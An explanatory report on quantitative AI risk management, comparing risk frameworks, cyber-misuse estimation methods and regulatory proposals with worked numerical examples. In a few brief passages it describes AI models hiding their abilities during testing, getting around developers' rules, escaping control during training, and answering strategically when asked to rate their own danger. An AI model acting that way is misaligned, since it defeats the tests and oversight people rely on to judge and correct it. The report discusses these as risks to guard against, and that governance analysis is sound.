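A developer can do most of this before the final training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the model. By then it should have modelled the known risks, set the limit and chosen the paired thresholds. Campos and colleagues argue for starting early because strong security takes a long time to build, and because staff who are still analysing risks close to a release date will be under commercial pressure to compromise. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, so developers can use them to predict which KRI thresholds a model will probably cross and have the safeguards ready.

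During training, the developer mainly has to measure the KRIs and continue open-ended red teaming. It should repeat its tests whenever computing power has grown by a set proportion and at fixed intervals, because people find ways to get more out of a model after training. Testers should try as hard as real attackers would to bring out dangerous abilities. The developer can't leave all testing until release, because a model might escape control during training. After release, real incidents can show that the original estimate was too low.

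This schedule depends on forecasts, and AI has repeatedly progressed faster than test designers expected. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warns that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". A developer that prepared for a 60% score and got 80% would have an expensive model with inadequate safeguards and face the commercial pressure that early planning was supposed to avoid.

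A promise to stop is hardest to keep at that point. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from such a promise.

### Checks inside the company

The framework's governance rules divide responsibility so that nobody who wants to release a model is the only judge of its risk. The risk owner, a named senior manager responsible for a particular risk, decides whether to go ahead under rules the company wrote beforehand. A chief risk officer, who owns no risks and so has no release to defend, challenges the risk estimate with help from a central team. The board of directors oversees the decision. Internal auditors check whether the whole process works and report to a board committee instead of to the managers they examine. External auditors add expertise that the internal ones may lack.

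Campos and colleagues also cover company culture. They recommend anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation, because people several levels below senior management may be the first to notice a problem, and each layer of managers has an incentive to pass on good news. They also want companies to disclose the risks their products pose to society, explain how they manage those risks, and report incidents to regulators or an industry body.

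These checks could catch an estimate that someone skewed to meet a deadline. They are less likely to catch a mistake that everyone in the company shares, such as overlooking a scenario. The outside testers matter more for catching that kind of mistake.

The developer keeps its results in a continuously updated risk register. For each risk, the register lists the owner, the level before and after safeguards, the KRIs and KCIs and how their levels correspond, the state of the safeguards, and a plan of action. A regulator would probably be most interested in the risk that remains after safeguards. But the register is internal, so anyone drafting a reporting duty would have to require developers to submit it.

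### Who sets the limit now, and who should

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit through a democratically legitimate process, as the FAA does for aircraft failures. For now, companies set it implicitly when they choose their safeguards. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want each company to state its limit, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. The 10% limit they use as an illustration would be such a departure.

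In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* described companies' thresholds as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

Companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's lower threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues worry that companies will feel pressure to match the rival with the weakest rule, and propose a common minimum that outsiders could audit.

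*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that regulators would find it much easier to set a risk limit than capability thresholds, because the technology changes quickly. This is plausible, since a limit on the chance of a $500 million attack doesn't need revising whenever models become too capable for a benchmark. But compliance with a risk limit would be harder to check, because a regulator can't repeat the judgements that connect a test score to the damage.

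### A regulatory version

In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues, also at SaferAI, outlined how a government could use risk estimates:

1. The regulator requires developers to model risks using detailed scenarios, and to account for the way one failure can make another more likely.
2. Each developer estimates how much harm its system could cause, for example in deaths or dollars, and how likely that harm is.
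3. Independent experts audit the work.
4. The regulator compares the results with a limit set in advance before it certifies the system for deployment.

Under the February framework, the developer compares its own results with the limit. In this version, the developer would have to give a regulator a probability estimate, and permission to deploy would depend on that estimate.

Touzet and colleagues present this as "one potential example" and do not draft a law. They leave policymakers to decide whether risk modelling should be mandatory, who should audit it, whether to publish the results, and whether AI needs an international body like those for aviation and nuclear energy. A developer could instead use its estimates as evidence in a safety case. But Touzet and colleagues don't think a safety case can replace risk modelling, because people who set out to show that a system is safe may overlook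 ways it could fail.

The fourth step is the hardest to justify today because, as Campos and colleagues concede, current methods can't rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI level keeps risk below the limit. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* points to nuclear power, where the first estimates were poor but producing them led experts to publish their methods, invite criticism and improve. That history supports requiring estimates more than it supports basing licences on them, which the NRC declined to do. A government could likewise adopt the first three steps and add the fourth once independent teams analysing the same model reach similar results.

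Certification before deployment would also come too late for some dangers. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and Campos and colleagues warn that loss of control could occur during training. A regulator could require a certificate before training as well, but it would then have to rely on forecasts of the model's capabilities.

### The case for deterministic guarantees

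Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that regulators should demand deterministic proof of safety against them, not just probability estimates. Their main support is that all five industries they reviewed have at least some deterministic requirements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mentions another parallel in the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which prohibit these weapons outright instead of managing their risks.

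Neither precedent fully supports the claim. Reactor designers show that a reactor can survive specified accidents, not that a worse accident has zero probability. The treaties ban weapons without requiring anyone to prove the weapons are safe, so the equivalent for AI would be a ban on certain systems.

The industrial examples do support more modest deterministic requirements. For instance, a regulator could require that no single employee's stolen password be enough to copy a model, which is a requirement developers could meet today.

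AI developers can't provide the stronger proof for current models. They build a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it fits its training data, rather than designing it part by part as engineers design a reactor, and nobody has a blueprint of the resulting logic. Touzet and colleagues describe several obstacles this creates. People use general-purpose models in countless ways, and new abilities can appear unexpectedly, so analysts can't draw up a complete list of credible accidents. Models sometimes get around the rules that developers give them, so even a well-defined boundary might not hold. Developers also can't stage a real loss of control to test their safeguards, and they don't know which measurements would warn of one.

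Touzet and colleagues suspect that guarantees will become necessary at about the capability level where probabilistic estimates become less reliable. By then, models may be too capable for the available tests to measure, or may routinely hide their abilities during testing. Better KRIs would be little help in that case, because the test scores would be misleading. They therefore call for urgent research into AI systems that can be proven safe, such as those Dalrymple and colleagues propose, and into methods for understanding how existing models make decisions.

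## Building the estimate

A developer that has to report a probability of catastrophe must work out how its model could lead to harm and estimate how likely each route is. Touzet and colleagues found that AI researchers usually do only one of these. Those who calculate tend to quantify whatever they can measure, while those who write detailed scenarios seldom estimate the probability of those scenarios.

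Other industries have techniques for both jobs. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten of them, including three for finding risks, five for analysing them and two for judging how serious they are. Bow-tie analysis, for example, puts a dangerous event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards against each in between. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates separately, learn what the others thought and why, and then revise their estimates. Koessler and Schuett wanted AI companies to adopt such techniques but did not expect them to be enough for catastrophic risks.

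Three later methods come closer to producing a figure that a developer could report. Their inventors recommend them to inform decisions by companies and regulators, but none comes with a legal duty to file the result.

### PRA for AI

Analysts who start from well-known scenarios, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot about viruses, may never consider less familiar ones. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the AI system instead. A neural network has no parts list like a reactor's, so the paper's version of probabilistic risk assessment, PRA for AI, starts from "aspects" of the system.

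The aspects fall into four categories: capabilities, such as writing code; domain knowledge, such as virology; affordances, meaning what the system's setting lets it do, such as browse the web; and impact domains, the areas of life where harm could occur. For each aspect, the assessor considers whether its absence currently prevents some harm and what it could make possible in combination with others. The assessor also considers how both skill and lack of skill could cause harm, since a model that understands drug interactions could help a poisoner, while one that only seems to understand them could lead to a patient's death.

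The assessor then traces pathways forwards from an aspect of the system to a harm, and backwards from a harm to the aspects that would enable it. For example, an assessor who starts from a regional blackout might notice that attackers need detailed knowledge of one type of control equipment, and then check whether the model can supply that knowledge.

The next step is to estimate likelihood. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, PRA for AI suggests multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model can write working malware for power stations, a 10% chance that someone uses it for this within a year, and a 1% chance that such an attempt causes a regional blackout:

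0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0009, or 0.09% a year

The assessor would report a likelihood band instead of 0.09%. Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities need the kind of historical record insurers have, so they use bands that each span about a factor of ten. If one band ran from 0.01% to 0.1%, the blackout would fall in it. The assessor combines this band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten risk levels.

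Bands avoid false precision, but they can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. The estimated risk of a blackout could rise from 0.02% to 0.09% without leaving its band. If the assessor then raised the last probability in the example from 1% to 1.2%, the estimate would rise to 0.108% and move up a band, even though the evidence had barely changed.

A workbook gathers the results into a report card, with risk levels for each category of aspect. Separate documents record the evidence and assumptions, which may be more useful to a reviewer than the levels. Someone who thinks the 10% is too low can replace it and recalculate, which isn't possible with Anthropic's verbal ratings. Wisakanto and colleagues want decision-makers to consider the report card alongside criteria for acceptable risk and other evidence.

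*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from SaferAI, objects that such a broad search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. A developer would still have to choose a few for closer study.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI's own method covers fewer scenarios in more depth. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides the work into six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, most of which analysts can drop as unrealistic, historically rare or unlikely to change much with AI.
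2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each stage of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using past incidents.
4. Choose key risk indicators (KRIs), which in practice are benchmarks, and rank their tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
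6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times.

In the second step, narrow stages are easier to match with a benchmark and show where an attack is most likely to fail. But experts may picture a different attack at each stage, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could really happen. SaferAI therefore stops dividing a stage once an expert can estimate it.

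SaferAI tested the third step by asking a cybersecurity expert to review twelve baseline probabilities. It had falsified three of them, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer in one field, but a regulator could easily repeat it to check whether a company's reviewers are reading carefully.

The fifth step takes the most labour. For example, an expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malware if it has a model that reliably solves a particular coding task but usually fails at harder ones. For each question, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the extremes. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. One scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

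### An invented cyber estimate

Suppose a developer has to report how much a new model would add to the risk of ransomware attacks on large companies. Its analysts compare two versions of the coming year. In one, the developer releases the model with its planned safeguards. In the other, it does not, but all other models remain on sale. These are their central estimates, all invented:

| | Without the model | With the model |
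|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 200 | 300 |
| Share that succeed | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Successful attacks per year | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average loss per success | $40 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss per year | $40 million | $120 million |

The model adds $80 million a year to the expected loss. But this doesn't tell a regulator how likely a catastrophe is. For that, the analysts need the share of successful attacks that cause catastrophic losses. Suppose 2% of them cost more than $1 billion. The expected number of such attacks is then 0.02 a year without the model and 0.048 with it. If attacks occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is:

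Without the model: 1 − e^(−0.02) = 2.0%

With the model: 1 − e^(−0.048) = 4.7%

The marginal risk of a billion-dollar attack is therefore about 2.7 percentage points a year.

The 2% share is both very important to the estimate and the hardest figure to support. Without the model, billion-dollar attacks happen about once in fifty years, yet they account for at least half of the expected loss. A few years without one would be weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. The analysts left the share at 2% even though they expected the average loss to grow. If the share rose to 3% with the model, the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack would be 6.9% instead of 4.7%.

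SaferAI's method doesn't supply this share. The ranges its experts give for average damage reflect their uncertainty about the average, not the variation between attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses, and recommends modelling those separately. That separate model is essential if a law defines catastrophic harm as a loss above $1 billion.

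The breakdown also shows where safeguards would help. Attacks become 1.5 times as frequent, 1.6 times as likely to succeed and 1.25 times as costly when they succeed, so the expected loss triples. If the developer could bring the success rate back down to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall from $120 million to $75 million. Bringing the average loss per successful attack back down to $40 million would reduce the expected loss only to $96 million.

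A single figure would overstate what the analysts know. Suppose they are 90% confident that the number of attacks, the success rate and the average loss with the model are each within a factor of two of the table. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $15 million and the three highest $960 million, but all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the quantities vary independently and errors in either direction are equally likely, a simulation would put the expected loss between about $36 million and $400 million with 90% confidence. The range would be wider if one ability, such as finding software flaws, raised all three quantities.

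The simulated results would have a median of $120 million but a mean of about $157 million, because the high draws are further from the middle than the low ones. A developer that wanted to look safe would report the median. A reporting rule should specify whether developers must report the median or the mean, and should require the range as well.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the six steps most fully in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models, with attackers ranging from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a government that steals weapon designs. They divided the attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. In each model, an attack succeeds only if every stage it includes succeeds.

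For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, a simple calculation of the baseline runs as follows. Ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because the analysts assumed that 30% of victims pay, at $550,000 each. Even these historical figures are uncertain. Security companies' averages for ransom payments ranged from about $550,000 to $2.7 million, partly because they covered different victims. As a check, the analysts calculated that each gang member would earn about $210,000 a year before costs, which they considered plausible.

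To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. These nine worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, where each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, twice. For the other eight models, the team used a language model to simulate experts.

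The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage. Some thought AI would bring many new criminals into ransomware. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier. They said the gangs that supply the software want partners with a reputation, and that one gang, LockBit, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. A harder hacking benchmark would not settle this disagreement, because it would still measure only technical skill.

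In seven of the nine risk models, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. The estimates rose further when the analysts assumed an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks they had selected. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

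In the other two models, which covered espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, October 2025 AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the largest losses and so lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

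The ranges were very wide. These are the simulated experts' results for ransomware attacks on smaller companies:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest selected tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Better AI nearly doubles the most likely yearly loss, but the top of each range is roughly 100 to 200 times the bottom. A regulatory limit of $500 million a year would fall within both ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as judging which stage of an attack defenders should work on first.

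The link between benchmarks and harm was weak in places. The analysts used Cybench to estimate how well AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well criminals could encrypt a victim's files. They also needed a rule for placing a real AI system on their difficulty scale. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, only two of them among the 14 easiest. They treated it as able to solve all 14 and nothing harder. Another reasonable rule could have placed it elsewhere and changed every estimate based on that benchmark.

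A developer could not file these results unchanged, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that attackers get past a model's safeguards, but they left this factor out because determined attackers could usually get past them. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score in Anthropic's Cybench tests, so the upper level of ability is no longer hypothetical on that benchmark.

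### Language models as simulated experts

The nine models required thousands of estimates, far more than nine people had time to provide. Murray and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Claude had to analyse a benchmark task, consider what else a model able to solve it could do, give an estimate and check its own confidence. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

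Both real experts and experts simulated by a language model made estimates for ransomware attacks against smaller companies. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

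The human experts became less certain when they considered abilities that no AI had yet shown, but the language model did not. It also sometimes predicted less danger from a model that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions specified that such a model could solve all the easier tasks too. Its five characters agreed with one another more than the real experts did, perhaps because they were really one source. If so, averaging their answers would do little to correct a shared mistake.

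*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports more encouraging tests, in which simulated estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench differed by at most 3.6 percentage points for the same AI systems. But estimates can agree and still be wrong, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes accuracy against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem.

The same workshop report warns of circularity, because the tool making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates, and its own Cybench score defined the current level of AI. Under a reporting duty, a developer might ask its own model how dangerous that model is. A sufficiently capable model might recognise why it is being asked and answer strategically. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to use another company's model and asking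 for the full instructions given to it.

The one direct comparison suggests that language models could fill in the many stage-by-stage probabilities, with humans checking a sample, while human experts estimate the number of attackers and the losses. Those experts are hard to find because they need to understand both AI and the field in question. Participants in the workshop thought skilled general forecasters might replace some of them, but were unsure whether this would work for highly technical questions.

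### A Bayesian network for tracking a threshold

SaferAI's method produces an expected loss. The Berkeley paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* instead proposes to calculate the probability that a risk has crossed a stated threshold, and to update it as evidence arrives. It recommends a Bayesian network for this. (SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply the stages of an attack.)

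A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, connected by arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is a doubling of losses from phishing within a year. It depends on whether a new model can write phishing emails as well as an expert, and on whether companies' email filters keep up. The table for the threshold might be:

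| Chance that losses double | Filters keep up | Filters fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes as well as an expert | 10% | 50% |
| It does not | 1% | 10% |

Before testing, analysts think there is a 60% chance that the model writes at expert level and a 70% chance that the filters keep up. Weighting the four entries by these chances gives about a 15% probability of crossing the threshold.

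The developer then runs a test that recognises expert-level models 80% of the time but also passes 20% of weaker ones. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it writes at expert level rises from 60% to 86%, and the chance of crossing the threshold rises to 19%. Analysts can also estimate the effect of a response. If a new government programme made it 90% likely that filters keep up, the risk would fall to 12%. They can also infer a likely cause from an outcome. If losses did double, there would be a 69% chance that the filters had fallen behind.

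The network's estimate improves on a fixed cut-off on a test score because it accounts for the test's errors and for changes in defence. The same network can also use different kinds of evidence. The Berkeley paper cites a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which an automated AI system researched its targets and sent them phishing emails. Of those targets, 54% clicked, about the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The study also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. The click rate bears on the model node and the detection rate on the filter node. Neither can be entered directly in the table, because someone must first judge how attackers and companies will behave outside an experiment.

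That gap is the method's main weakness. The Berkeley paper presents its own phishing network as an illustration and acknowledges that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. The tables also grow quickly. A node with ten causes, each with three possible states, needs 59,049 rows. Because arrows cannot form a loop, a basic network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Analysts have to keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers.

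### Which method suits which question

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* broadly agreed that regulators will need several models, because a good model for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed may be a poor one for choosing between safeguards. The three methods compare as follows:

| | PRA for AI | SaferAI's six steps | Berkeley's Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
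| Starts from | The system's aspects | A specific attack | A stated threshold |
| Produces | Risk levels in broad bands | A range for expected yearly loss | A probability of crossing the threshold |
| Suits | Searching for dangers nobody has modelled | Comparing safeguards, where past incidents provide a baseline | Monitoring a known risk as evidence changes |

In the invented ransomware case, the probabilities of 2.0% and 4.7% would both fall in the same band if PRA for AI had one from 1% to 10% a year, so the report card would show no change. The six steps would show that the expected loss had tripled. With a separate model of extreme losses, they would also give the two probabilities. A Bayesian network could then update the 4.7% estimate when criminals got past a safeguard or companies improved their defences.

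Loss of control has no baseline. PRA for AI can at least organise the possible routes to it and put each in a broad band, though those bands would rest almost entirely on judgement.

A developer could use the methods in sequence, first searching widely for dangers with PRA for AI, then applying the six steps to the most serious ones that have a usable record, and finally maintaining a network for any risk close to a limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* supports starting with PRA for AI, which it describes as a base on which the more detailed methods can build.

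Even then, the total would probably be too low. The workshop's participants noted that any set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so many current methods in effect give a lower bound. This matters less when comparing two safeguards than when certifying that a model is within a limit. If a developer reports a 0.8% yearly risk from nine scenarios and the limit is 1%, it has shown only that those nine fit within the limit. A reporting rule should therefore require a list of the dangers the developer identified but did not quantify.

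## Checking whether an estimate can support a decision

A reviewer can see from a list of unquantified dangers what an estimate leaves out, but not how much the omissions matter. Twenty-two experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed this problem, among others, at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The report's lead writers include developers of SaferAI's six-step method and Berkeley's Bayesian network, so many of its criticisms apply to their own work. The report answers few of the questions it raises, but it is a good guide to where an estimate is likely to be weak.

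### What the estimate leaves out

An estimate built from a few scenarios is a lower bound on the total risk, but showing that the risk is below a safety limit requires an upper bound. A lower bound can still justify refusing permission. If the limit is 1% a year and nine scenarios add up to 1.3%, the regulator can refuse without waiting for a tenth scenario, provided the nine estimates are sound. SaferAI's cyber risk models assume that attackers get past every safeguard, so even a partial total could be too high for a well-protected AI model.

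Nobody has an objective test for how many scenarios are enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have established lists of attack methods, and loss of control has no past cases to suggest what is missing. SaferAI mostly chose scenarios that resemble past attacks, although experts had suggested stranger ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defends this choice by arguing that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument is reasonable for average losses but less reassuring for catastrophes, because defenders are least prepared for attacks they have never seen.

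Bayesian networks usually include a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome happens in a way nobody modelled. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity. If the modelled risk is 0.8% and the leak is 0.5%, the total is about 1.3%, which is over the limit. The 0.5% would be a guess, but so is zero, which is almost certainly too low.

Some errors affect every scenario at once. Tests may understate what a model can do because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model hid its abilities. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.8% if the tests were accurate and 5% if they missed something important, and there is a 10% chance that they did:

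0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.22%

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that the chance of such a failure will outweigh every other input once analysts include it. METR's reviewers had a similar doubt about Anthropic's risk report.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%, which is 16 times as high.

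Real attacks probably fall in between. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but an attacker picked at random has about a 30% chance of completing all five. AI can link the steps in the same way, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is "rarely justified".

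Dependence has the opposite effect when an attacker has five alternative routes and needs only one of them to work:

| How the five chances are related | All five steps must succeed | One of five routes is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 97% |
| Half the attackers skilled, half unskilled | 30% | 70% |
| Always succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% |

Assuming independence can therefore make a long chain of steps look too safe and a set of alternative routes look too dangerous.

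Multiplying the steps' probabilities can be correct. Murray and colleagues asked their experts how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had succeeded. If success at the first step guaranteed the rest, the experts would answer 50% for that step and 100% for the other four, and the product would correctly be 50%. A reviewer should therefore read the questions the experts answered as well as their answers.

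SaferAI's models still treat each step as either a success or a failure, so an attacker who breaks in but leaves traces has the same chance at the next step as one who leaves none. The models also don't connect the chance of success with the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. If AI doubled the success rate and this in turn doubled the number of attackers, losses would quadruple.

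Modelling the link between every pair of quantities would take a lot of work. Five quantities form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and the 14 tactics in the catalogue that SaferAI uses form 91. Touzet and colleagues list a tool called a copula, which links several probabilities without changing any of them individually. But someone has to estimate how strong each link is, and that estimate may be too uncertain to be useful. The workshop's participants saw this as a good reason to use fewer quantities.

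Analysts can also do a quick check without knowing how the stages are related, because a chain of stages can't succeed more often than its least likely stage. In the earlier example of a biological attack, the three stages had chances of 10%, 5% and 20%, which multiply to 0.1%. If the analysts had estimated each stage separately, ignoring the others, the true figure could be as high as 5%. If the model would stay within the limit even at 5%, it passes.

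### Testing an estimate without a catastrophe

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked against past events, as insurers check flood models against flood records, because catastrophes of the kind they describe have not happened. Waiting for one would defeat the purpose of estimating the risk. Ten years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence of how large the risk is, since the chance of that happening would be 99% if the true risk were 0.1% a year and 90% if it were 1% a year.

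The workshop did not settle what evidence should be enough to support a decision, but its participants discussed several partial checks. One is back-testing, in which analysts compare a risk model's estimates with past incidents. Smaller cyberattacks are common enough to allow this comparison. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the recorded yearly damage barely changes, something in the model is probably wrong.

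Estimates need to be compared with narrow measures of harm. SaferAI's most likely figure for yearly ransomware losses at smaller companies rises from $103 million to $196 million with better AI. That increase would be too small to see in the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which Anterola and colleagues put between $100 billion and $1 trillion. One of SaferAI's models also implies that once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which it steals a victim's files and encrypts them. This prediction would be easier to check because security firms should be able to notice the rise.

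Even then, the count could change for other reasons. Murray and colleagues mention that the Cl0p gang was once known for double extortion but increasingly just steals data. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and public records of software flaws typically don't show whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI, it will become harder to tell what would have happened without AI. Back-testing can expose a bad estimate of common attacks, but it provides little evidence about the chance of a billion-dollar attack.

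Researchers can also test one part of a risk model at a time. For example, they can give some novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI model and see how much better they do at a task than novices without it. SaferAI wants to publish its predictions before such experiments, so that it can't adjust them afterwards. If the results match the predictions, that would support the estimate for that stage of an attack, but not the estimate of how many people will attempt one.

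In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change one input at a time and see how far the result moves. The invented ransomware estimate in the previous section had 300 attacks a year, of which 0.8% succeeded, and 2% of the successes cost more than $1 billion. That gave a 4.7% yearly chance of at least one billion-dollar attack. These are the results of varying two of the inputs:

| Input | Range tried | Yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack |
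|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 0.6% to 1% | 3.5% to 5.8% |
| Share of successes that cost over $1 billion | 0.5% to 5% | 1.2% to 11% |

Under a 6% limit, uncertainty about the success rate wouldn't change the decision, but uncertainty about the share of very costly attacks could. The developer should therefore focus on that share. A sensitivity analysis can't reveal a missing scenario, however, because it only varies what is already in the risk model.

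The workshop's participants also suggested checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Analysts can measure importance with Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs. In the ransomware example, the expected loss tripled, and the version of the calculation that Murray and colleagues use attributes 43% of the increase to the higher success rate, 37% to the larger number of attacks and 20% to the larger average loss. If a second panel's answers put the average loss first, the estimate would be a poor guide to which safeguard to buy. A stable order shows that the risk model is consistent but not that it is correct, since both panels may have worked from the same faulty list of steps.

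The last check is to build several risk models and compare them. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Risk modellers can't weight models of AI catastrophes this way, because none has a record of predicting them. If two models give different estimates, analysts can still look for the assumption responsible. Similar estimates should raise confidence, but not by much if both models relied on the same experts or the same benchmark.

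### What different decisions require

An estimate can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. Suppose two teams estimate the expected yearly loss from the same AI model (the figures are invented):

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safeguard | $60 million | $600 million |
| Identity checks on users | $30 million | $350 million |
| Better filters on requests | $20 million | $200 million |

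Both teams rank the filters first, so a developer that can add only one safeguard can choose the filters without knowing which team is right. But if the regulator's limit is $100 million, it would allow release with no extra safeguard under Team A's figures and forbid release even with the filters under Team B's.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws the same distinction between choosing safeguards and enforcing a limit. But even a ranking of safeguards can be wrong if the scenarios left out favour a different one. If neither team considered theft of the model, they would miss that stronger security might work better than both options.

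Decisions about spending fall in between, because they depend on the order of magnitude. Filters that cost $5 million a year would be worth buying on either team's figures. At $100 million, they would be worth it only if Team B was right, since Team A expects them to save $40 million.

Adding detail to an estimate doesn't necessarily make it good enough to support a harder decision. Many of the workshop's participants doubted that complex risk models were worthwhile with so little evidence. An estimate of 3.72% from forty poorly supported inputs is no better than "between 1% and 10%" from five, and readers are more likely to trust it too much.

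A regulator should permit a release based on an estimate only if the top of the range is below the limit after allowing for missing scenarios, inaccurate tests and linked steps. SaferAI estimated a range of yearly losses from ransomware attacks on smaller companies, given the AI of October 2025. That scenario could pass only if the limit were more than 16 times the most likely loss, even before these allowances. When ranges are this wide, an estimate can support permission only if its central figure is far below the limit.

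### What a developer should submit with the number

The workshop's report recommends that developers disclose their assumptions and evidence in a structured form, that independent organisations have the capacity to check them, and that regulators draw on several risk models. Its other recommendations concern who may see the information, legal protection for people who report in good faith, and shared systems for reporting incidents.

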